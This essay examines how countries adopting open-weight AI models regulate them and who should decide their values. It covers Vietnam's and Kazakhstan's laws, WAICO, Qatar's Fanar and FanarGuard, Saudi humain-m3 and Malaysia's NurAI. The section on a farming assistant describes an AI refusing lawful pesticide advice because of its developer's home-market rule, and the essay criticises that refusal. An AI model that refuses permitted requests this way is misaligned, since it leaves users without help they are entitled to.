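Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and requires suppliers to have high-risk systems assessed before use. The duties depend on what a system does, so a Vietnamese company building a high-risk medical product needs the same assessment whether it uses Qwen or Gemma. The law also forbids using AI to make or spread forged content that could seriously harm national security or public order. This ban covers faked evacuation orders, but a government could stretch it to cover political satire.

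Kazakhstan's AI law, which came into force in January 2026, bans systems that manipulate people, exploit the vulnerable or score citizens on their social behaviour. These bans closely resemble those in the European Union's AI Act. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has only a voluntary guide for companies that design or use AI. It published the guide in 2024, drawing heavily on an earlier framework from Singapore, and later extended it to generative AI.

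Neither law has an import check for weights. A developer in Hanoi or Almaty can download Kimi K3 without asking anyone, and the law applies only once the developer turns it into a product. Regulating at that stage is sensible, since governments can't stop downloads and a model's risks depend on its use. But it leaves the local company responsible for faults in training that it had no part in and often can't inspect. A clinic's supplier can test how Qwen answers patients, but neither the supplier nor its regulator can look up what Alibaba filtered out of the training data.

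### Who belongs and who sets the tests

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement creating the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories include Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal and Pakistan, as well as Russia, which Chatham House counts as part of the Global South. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Cao and Sun's (2026) article for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

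*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. Neither description mentions testing models for dangerous abilities or who would write such tests. China proposed the organisation and hosts it, so its officials will probably have the most influence over the first drafts, but Brazil and Indonesia have their own interests and could resist.

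Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier, but with access to models instead of development finance. They see an important difference in that the benefits have already been handed over. Nobody has to join WAICO to download Qwen, so China can't attach conditions to that access as a bank can to its next loan. China has more control over the help it offers alongside the models, including some 5,000 training opportunities through groupings such as ASEAN and the African Union. These courses could teach Chinese testing methods to the officials who later write their countries' rules.

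At the BRICS summit in September, Xi proposed an open-source AI community for this group of large emerging economies, which includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. It would promote cooperation on language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026). As described there, the proposal covers sharing technology, not setting safety requirements.

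The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is closer to a body that sets tests. Its ten member governments, including the United States, share their evaluation methods. Kenya is the only African member, and neither China nor any Latin American country belongs. Members also run joint tests, including the ten-language test led by Singapore. Kenya's part in that test is a rare case of an adopting country helping to decide what testers ask a model and in which language.

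Just Security proposes that close partners in the network publish regular joint assessments of Chinese models, with help from countries such as India and Taiwan. One reason it gives is that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the resulting restrictions as American protectionism. Adopting countries would benefit from better tests, but those that joined on these terms would also help build Washington's case for restrictions. They would have reason to ask for the same tests of American open-weight models.

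ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a 2025 Chinese reasoning model gave harmful answers three times as often when CAICT, a Chinese government research academy, tried to provoke it. Chinese rules count some political content as harmful, so this figure isn't directly comparable with CAISI's.

### Signs of a common standard

In an article that Cheung and Wang quote, Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries which receive China's open models as a public good will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and argues that it is more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

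Zweifel-Keegan (2026) argues in *A view from DC* that as countries fine-tune a model like Kimi K3 and build tools around it, they spread reliance on Chinese standards and improve the underlying system for free. He may be right about technical standards such as file formats, but a developer in Jakarta who uses Moonshot's tools has not agreed to any safety rules about what people may ask the model.

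The laws of adopting countries don't support the stronger claim either. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, yet its list of banned uses resembles Europe's. Vietnam has also signed the WAICO agreement, and its law sorts systems by risk, much as Europe's does. These resemblances suggest that legislators chose to copy European rules, and they have no obvious connection to the models their countries use. If China's rules were spreading as Zhang expects, these laws might contain requirements like China's refusal quotas, but neither does.

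There are some signs of greater caution among Chinese developers. In an earlier CAISI test that Just Security describes, a DeepSeek model refused none of the requests for help with hacking or online fraud. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, though in a different test. Moonshot then went further and removed training material. But so far this is one company's policy for one model, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test.

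Some choices are also harder to remove from the weights than others. Volunteers can strip out refusals, including those that prevent real harm, but the same edit can leave a slant on Taiwan in place, as it did in Ko's copy of Qwen. An adopter may therefore get political norms it never asked for without the safety norms it would have wanted to keep.

American standards could spread differently, through contracts. The agency that houses CAISI can issue testing guidelines but can't make them binding. A Just Security article predicts that cloud companies and large buyers will adopt such guidelines first and that federal contracts will require them later, as happened with earlier guidance on protecting government information. American companies dominate the world's cloud market, so tests written for the US government's purposes could reach a bank in Accra through its hosting contract, without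 any decision by Ghana. A bank that ran its own copy of the model would not be affected. In August the plan still lacked a clear order from the commerce secretary and a sufficient budget, which the article puts at $60 million a year.

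## Who should decide the values of an adopted model

If a hosting contract brings American safety tests to a bank in Accra, whether this wrongs the bank's customers depends on who had the right to choose the rules. The developer, the adopting state, the users and the communities a model affects all have some claim to that right, and their claims conflict.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that finding the correct moral theory would not settle who should decide a model's values. He notes that developers can only align a model with people's beliefs about what is good, and reasonable people disagree about that. Even someone who had found the true theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else, so building a powerful technology around it would impose it on people who don't accept it. Gabriel therefore asks how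 people who disagree could choose principles fairly.

### Four claims to authority

Someone has to choose a model's values, because even letting it answer every question is a choice. The case for letting the developer choose is that the developer trains the model, and journalists and regulators blame the developer when the model does harm. If whoever is held responsible for a product should decide how it behaves, Alibaba should decide how Qwen behaves.

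That argument works for a closed service but weakens once someone has downloaded the weights. Alibaba doesn't know what a clinic in Kampala does with Qwen, its licence disclaims liability, and bad answers harm the clinic's patients. Much of the responsibility has moved to the clinic, so by the same argument much of the authority should move too. The developer still has a say over what it releases. Moonshot was entitled to leave hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it would have shared the blame for attacks anywhere in the world, but it has no comparable stake in what an AI tutor in a Ugandan school teaches about marriage.

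The adopting state's claim to decide a model's values rests on self-government. A people may run its own schools and courts, the government acts for the people, and a model that teaches children or drafts court papers is part of those institutions. Gabriel finds it attractive to align AI with principles of justice that a society itself endorses. But he denies that ruling a country is enough to entitle someone to decide what AI may do there. A government may have taken power by force, or won an election in which chatbots were not an issue. The right to run schools also doesn't include a right to decide what adults may ask a model on their own phones.

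Users can claim that adults should decide what to consult, and that they consent to a model's values by picking it. But consent requires knowing what those values are and having an alternative. A pupil can't choose her school's AI tutor, and few people who pick a chatbot know how it handles a territorial dispute. Giving people whatever they seem to want has problems too. Gabriel notes that people want things that harm them, that they have preferences about how others should live, and that people who have had very little lower their expectations. Someone who has never had a useful tool in her own language may be content with a bad one.

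Affected communities base their claim on the principle that people subject to a decision should have a part in making it. A model can affect people who never use it, such as a defendant whose case file it summarises. Ubuntu, a tradition in southern African philosophy, supports this claim with the idea that "a person is a person through other persons". Gabriel draws on work by Thaddeus Metz and Sabelo Mhlambi to describe respect for relationships between people, including those that technology mediates, as part of human dignity. On this view, asking each user separately for consent overlooks how a model affects those relationships.

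It is hard to settle who speaks for a community. Elders, clerics and activists may each claim to, and a community whose ethic prizes harmony can be hard on members who dissent. The right to help decide a model's values therefore has to belong to all of a community's members, including dissenters, and not just to its leaders.

Each claim is convincing for only some decisions. Developers can decide which dangerous abilities to release, and states can, within limits, set rules for their own services. Adults can choose for themselves in private, and people whom a model will judge or represent should have a say in how it does so.

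### Whether adoption is digital colonialism

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, distinguish colonialism, which took land and labour and controlled social institutions directly, from coloniality, the patterns of power that survived it. Following the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, they describe this power as control over authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. They call these patterns "algorithmic coloniality" when they appear in how algorithms allocate resources and influence behaviour. They compare technology companies to the old imperial centres, and consumers and civil society to the periphery.

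Open-weight models fit this account. A few companies, mostly in two countries, decide which languages a model learns well, what it treats as normal in a family and which requests it declines. People in former colonies live with those decisions but had no part in them, and often can't avoid them because nearly all the most capable base models come from abroad. On this view, the wrong is that outsiders once again set the terms on which people learn and express themselves, even if the companies intend no harm and users are better off than they would be without a model.

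Critics of the colonialism charge say it denies adopters' agency. Unlike colonised peoples, who couldn't decline colonial rule, Sunbird chose to download Qwen and later used Gemma as well. Quansah (2025), in *DeepSeek R1*, sees open weights as an opportunity for African developers to add languages such as Hausa and Amharic and build products for local markets. He warns against "dependency on external players" but expects investment and policy to decide the outcome. Describing Africans only as recipients of technology leaves out the choices these developers make. It also suits governments that object to foreign values mainly because they want to impose their own.

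Mohamed and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They warn that dividing the world into North and South, or powerful and oppressed, can oversimplify people's lives, and they list "speaking for the oppressed" as a pitfall.

The charge of colonialism seems wrong for most adopters. Sunbird, for example, could compare suppliers and retrain the model it picked. But the charge seems right for many of the people adopters serve. A Dinka-speaking patient whose clinic uses a model that handles Dinka very poorly had no say in the choice, because neither the developer nor the clinic asked her. The clinic is then partly responsible, and talk of foreign colonisers tends to hide that.

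Mohamed and colleagues describe several approaches to decolonisation. One rejects imitation of the West, much as Vambo AI did when it trained an African model from scratch. Another adds neglected knowledge to what already exists, as Sunbird did with Qwen. Neither necessarily helps the Dinka speaker, because a local developer can overlook her as easily as a foreign one. She would gain more from a third approach, which puts marginalised people's needs at the centre of design.

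### Arab and Islamic norms on foreign models

Many governments are already trying to set the values of their own models. The Center for a New American Security counted 184 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries as of mid-2026, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026). The number that retrain an open-weight base model had more than doubled since late 2024. Some of the best-documented projects are in the Gulf, where governments can spend far more than Uganda's can.

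The main language model in Qatar's Fanar platform is a retrained version of Google's Gemma 3 (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, *Fanar 2.0*, 2026). Qatar nonetheless presents the platform as sovereign, with "no dependency on external AI providers". For the second version, the team continued Gemma's pretraining on about 120 billion tokens, then used records of users' conversations to adjust the model's cultural judgements. *Fanar* (2025), which describes the first version, names Qatar's communications ministry as the sponsor.

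On the team's own test of Arab cultural alignment, Fanar scored 4.32 and Google's chat version of Gemma scored 3.34. The gap was much smaller on a public test of Arab cultural values, where Fanar scored 82.7 and Gemma scored 80.2. Fanar did worse than Gemma on a hard mathematics exam, scoring 23% to Gemma's 40%.

A separate filter, FanarGuard, gives each answer one score for harmlessness and another for cultural fit. Abbas and colleagues publish examples of answers they consider safe but culturally misaligned. In one, a user's parents disapprove of the user's way of life, and the model replies that it is fine to set boundaries or keep a distance. In another, the model calls sex before marriage a personal choice. A recipe for Caribbean cake also counts as culturally misaligned because it contains rum.

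To define Arab norms in *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) started with answers that Fanar's users had flagged as culturally wrong, grouped them by subject and added further subjects, including secularism and leaving Islam. They then had two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma 2 and a model from the Canadian company Cohere score the training examples. If the models disagreed about cultural fit, the lowest score counted. A filter meant to protect Arab culture therefore learned much of its judgement from foreign models, though they followed scoring rules written in Qatar. Those rules give the lowest mark to answers that promote views in conflict with core religious values, so many of an Arab secularist's opinions would be marked as un-Arab.

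In Saudi Arabia, the foreign developer adapted the model. HUMAIN (2026), a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, announced humain-m3, an Arabic model, in September. Dou reports in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* that it is based on MiniMax-M3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to HUMAIN's statement in GDN Online, MiniMax delivered the model after further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. HUMAIN planned to release the weights in October, after "safety training and alignment", but did not specify whose norms the alignment would follow. HUMAIN also plans to develop Arabic models with the French company Mistral, so it isn't tied to MiniMax.

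Reports conflict on whether NurAI, the Malaysian assistant, is built on DeepSeek's open model. Salaam Gateway's *Malaysia’s Zetrix AI launches first Shariah-aligned large language model* describes it that way, but Free Malaysia Today's *Zetrix unveils AI chatbot for Muslims with DeepSeek’s knowhow* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers helped Zetrix build its own architecture. NurAI's pro-Beijing answers about the Uyghurs therefore can't be confidently attributed to DeepSeek's weights.

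The Islamic side of NurAI is better documented. A board of scholars supervises it, and Zetrix's *Malaysia Builds the World’s First Shariah-Aligned AI* lists Malaysia's Islamic development department and Egypt's Al-Azhar among its partners. The first release is for Malaysia, Indonesia and Brunei, where most Muslims follow the Shafi'i school of Islamic law. Zetrix plans to cover other schools later, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Zetrix AI to promote use of NurAI to global Muslim population*.

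Consent justifies a religious chatbot that believers choose for themselves, as they do when they subscribe to one of NurAI's paid versions, which cost $5 to $50 a month. It doesn't justify making the platform a basis for "shaping the thinking of the community", which Malaysia's deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, proposed at the launch, according to the state news agency Bernama. Zetrix is also working on using NurAI in Malaysia's Sharia courts, where people would encounter it without choosing to. The plan covers only administrative work, which is much easier to defend than letting it advise judges.

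### When the government adds its own censorship

It is technically plausible for a government to retrain Qwen so that it discusses Tiananmen openly but declines to criticize the president. China Media Project has pointed to real adaptations that narrowed what Chinese models say about human rights.

Sovereignty alone doesn't seem to be enough, because it would make both changes equally legitimate. Removing the foreign censorship gives citizens information, while adding the new rule protects the person who ordered it. Gabriel borrows a test from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or their place in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the president or a jailed journalist would be unlikely to accept the new rule. A defender of the rule could say that foreigners have no business objecting, but that wouldn't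 answer objections from the country's own journalists.

A restriction that most citizens want is a harder case. Gabriel proposes human rights as a limit that local support can't override, because many traditions, including African, Islamic and Confucian ones, contain justifications for them. He concedes that people agree more readily on protection from violence than on positive entitlements, so the limit rules out only some answers. For example, a Qatari model could advise a user to be patient with disapproving parents, but not if her parents beat her.

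### When the model serves the majority

Suppose a ministry is choosing between two ways for its national-language model to answer questions about marriage. The answers could follow the majority's customs, or they could describe the customs of both the majority and a minority that makes up a fifth of the population. The satisfaction scores for each option are invented and range from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average |
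|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's customs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Both groups' customs | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A ministry that maximises average satisfaction would choose the majority's customs, because the average would be (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74, compared with 0.7 for describing both groups' customs. A majority vote would give the same result. A ministry that gives priority to the worst-off would describe both, which raises the minority's satisfaction from 0.1 to 0.7 and lowers the majority's from 0.9 to 0.7. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people who didn't know their own position would tend to favour this priority.

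The problem remains when a local language replaces a foreign one. The Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, whom Mohamed and colleagues cite, wanted to end the unquestioned use of English in teaching and debate, but an Acholi speaker gains little if Luganda replaces English. Fatehkia and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they chose to capture sharp contrasts between Arab and Western norms rather than differences among Arab communities.

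Developers can fairly point out that some languages have almost no text to train on. This is a good excuse for a small non-profit whose model doesn't support a minority's language, but a poor one for a government that replaces officials who spoke that language with such a model.

### When a farming assistant refuses lawful advice

Suppose a farmer asks how to dilute a pesticide that is legal in her country but banned in the developer's. The assistant refuses because of a rule the developer wrote for its home market. The developer has a weak claim to decide this, since it neither sells the pesticide nor answers to the farmer's regulator. The farmer, her government and the company that built the assistant would all presumably want her to get the dilution right, and a refusal may lead her to guess.

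But her labourers breathe the spray, and a lax law may reflect the influence of pesticide sellers. A clear warning and advice on protective clothing would help the labourers more than a refusal. The developer has a better case for refusing if the farmer asks how to turn fertiliser into an explosive, even to clear stumps, because the same instructions could be used to kill people in any country.

This case is easier to resolve than the other two because hardly anyone local benefits from the refusal. The adopter mainly has to detect the refusal by testing the assistant on questions from farmers and agricultural advisers before releasing it.

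### Ways to let people take part

An adopter can start by asking the public. In a 2023 project, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained a model on the rules that won broad support. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules, and did about as well at mathematics and language. This is good evidence that developers can train a model on public input, but all the participants were from one rich country.

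Voting can't settle every dispute. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses to a request for a joke about a prophet.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devout | Refuse | Explain the controversy | Write the joke |
| Moderate | Explain the controversy | Write the joke | Refuse |
| Anti-censorship | Write the joke | Refuse | Explain the controversy |

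Two of the three groups prefer refusing over explaining, two prefer explaining over writing the joke, and two prefer writing the joke over refusing. Every option loses to another by two to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Gabriel cites theorems, beginning with Kenneth Arrow's work, that show how general such problems are. An adopter can sometimes avoid these problems by letting users choose. FanarGuard, for instance, scores harm and cultural fit separately, so a service could relax the cultural threshold for adults who ask and keep the limit on harm.

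Expert panels are quicker but less representative. HUMAIN refined another of its Arabic models, ALLaM 34B, with input from more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators. We can't tell from these totals how many were women, Shia Muslims or migrant workers. In Malaysia, Zetrix AI (2025) and the prime minister's religious affairs department signed a letter of intent to develop Sharia certification for AI. Muslim buyers would know from a certificate that scholars had approved a model, but certification wouldn't give non-Muslims a say over the model's use in public services.

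Adopters can also ask people to judge particular answers. Fatehkia and colleagues built a test from 1,008 questions on which Arab and Western answers would probably differ, and had three people rate 1,448 answers for cultural fit from 1 to 5. About 20% of the answers from Fanar and ALLaM scored below 3, compared with 30 to 37% for GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma. The test was probably harder for Fanar than for the other models, because most of the questions came from conversations in which Fanar's users had complained.

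The result is less representative than its size suggests because two of the raters were based in Egypt and one in Sudan, and all had doctorates in the social sciences. On average, each rater's score was 0.80 points away from the mean of the other two. FanarGuard's was 0.79 points from the mean of all three, so it matched these raters about as well as they matched one another. Neither figure measures how well it would match people with different backgrounds, such as a Moroccan farmer. Fatehkia and colleagues also found that some disagreements came from raters' discomfort with factual questions on sensitive subjects. An adopter should therefore separate questions of fact from questions of propriety, because otherwise a true answer may lose marks when raters are uncomfortable with it.

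Fatehkia and colleagues released their test publicly, so people outside the project, such as a Lebanese Christian or a Tunisian feminist, can read the questions, dispute the ratings and run the test again with other raters. A government that wants people to accept its model's values as the nation's could also release its test publicly, and publish the results separately for each region, religion and language. Minorities could then see how the model treats them before a school or court starts using it.
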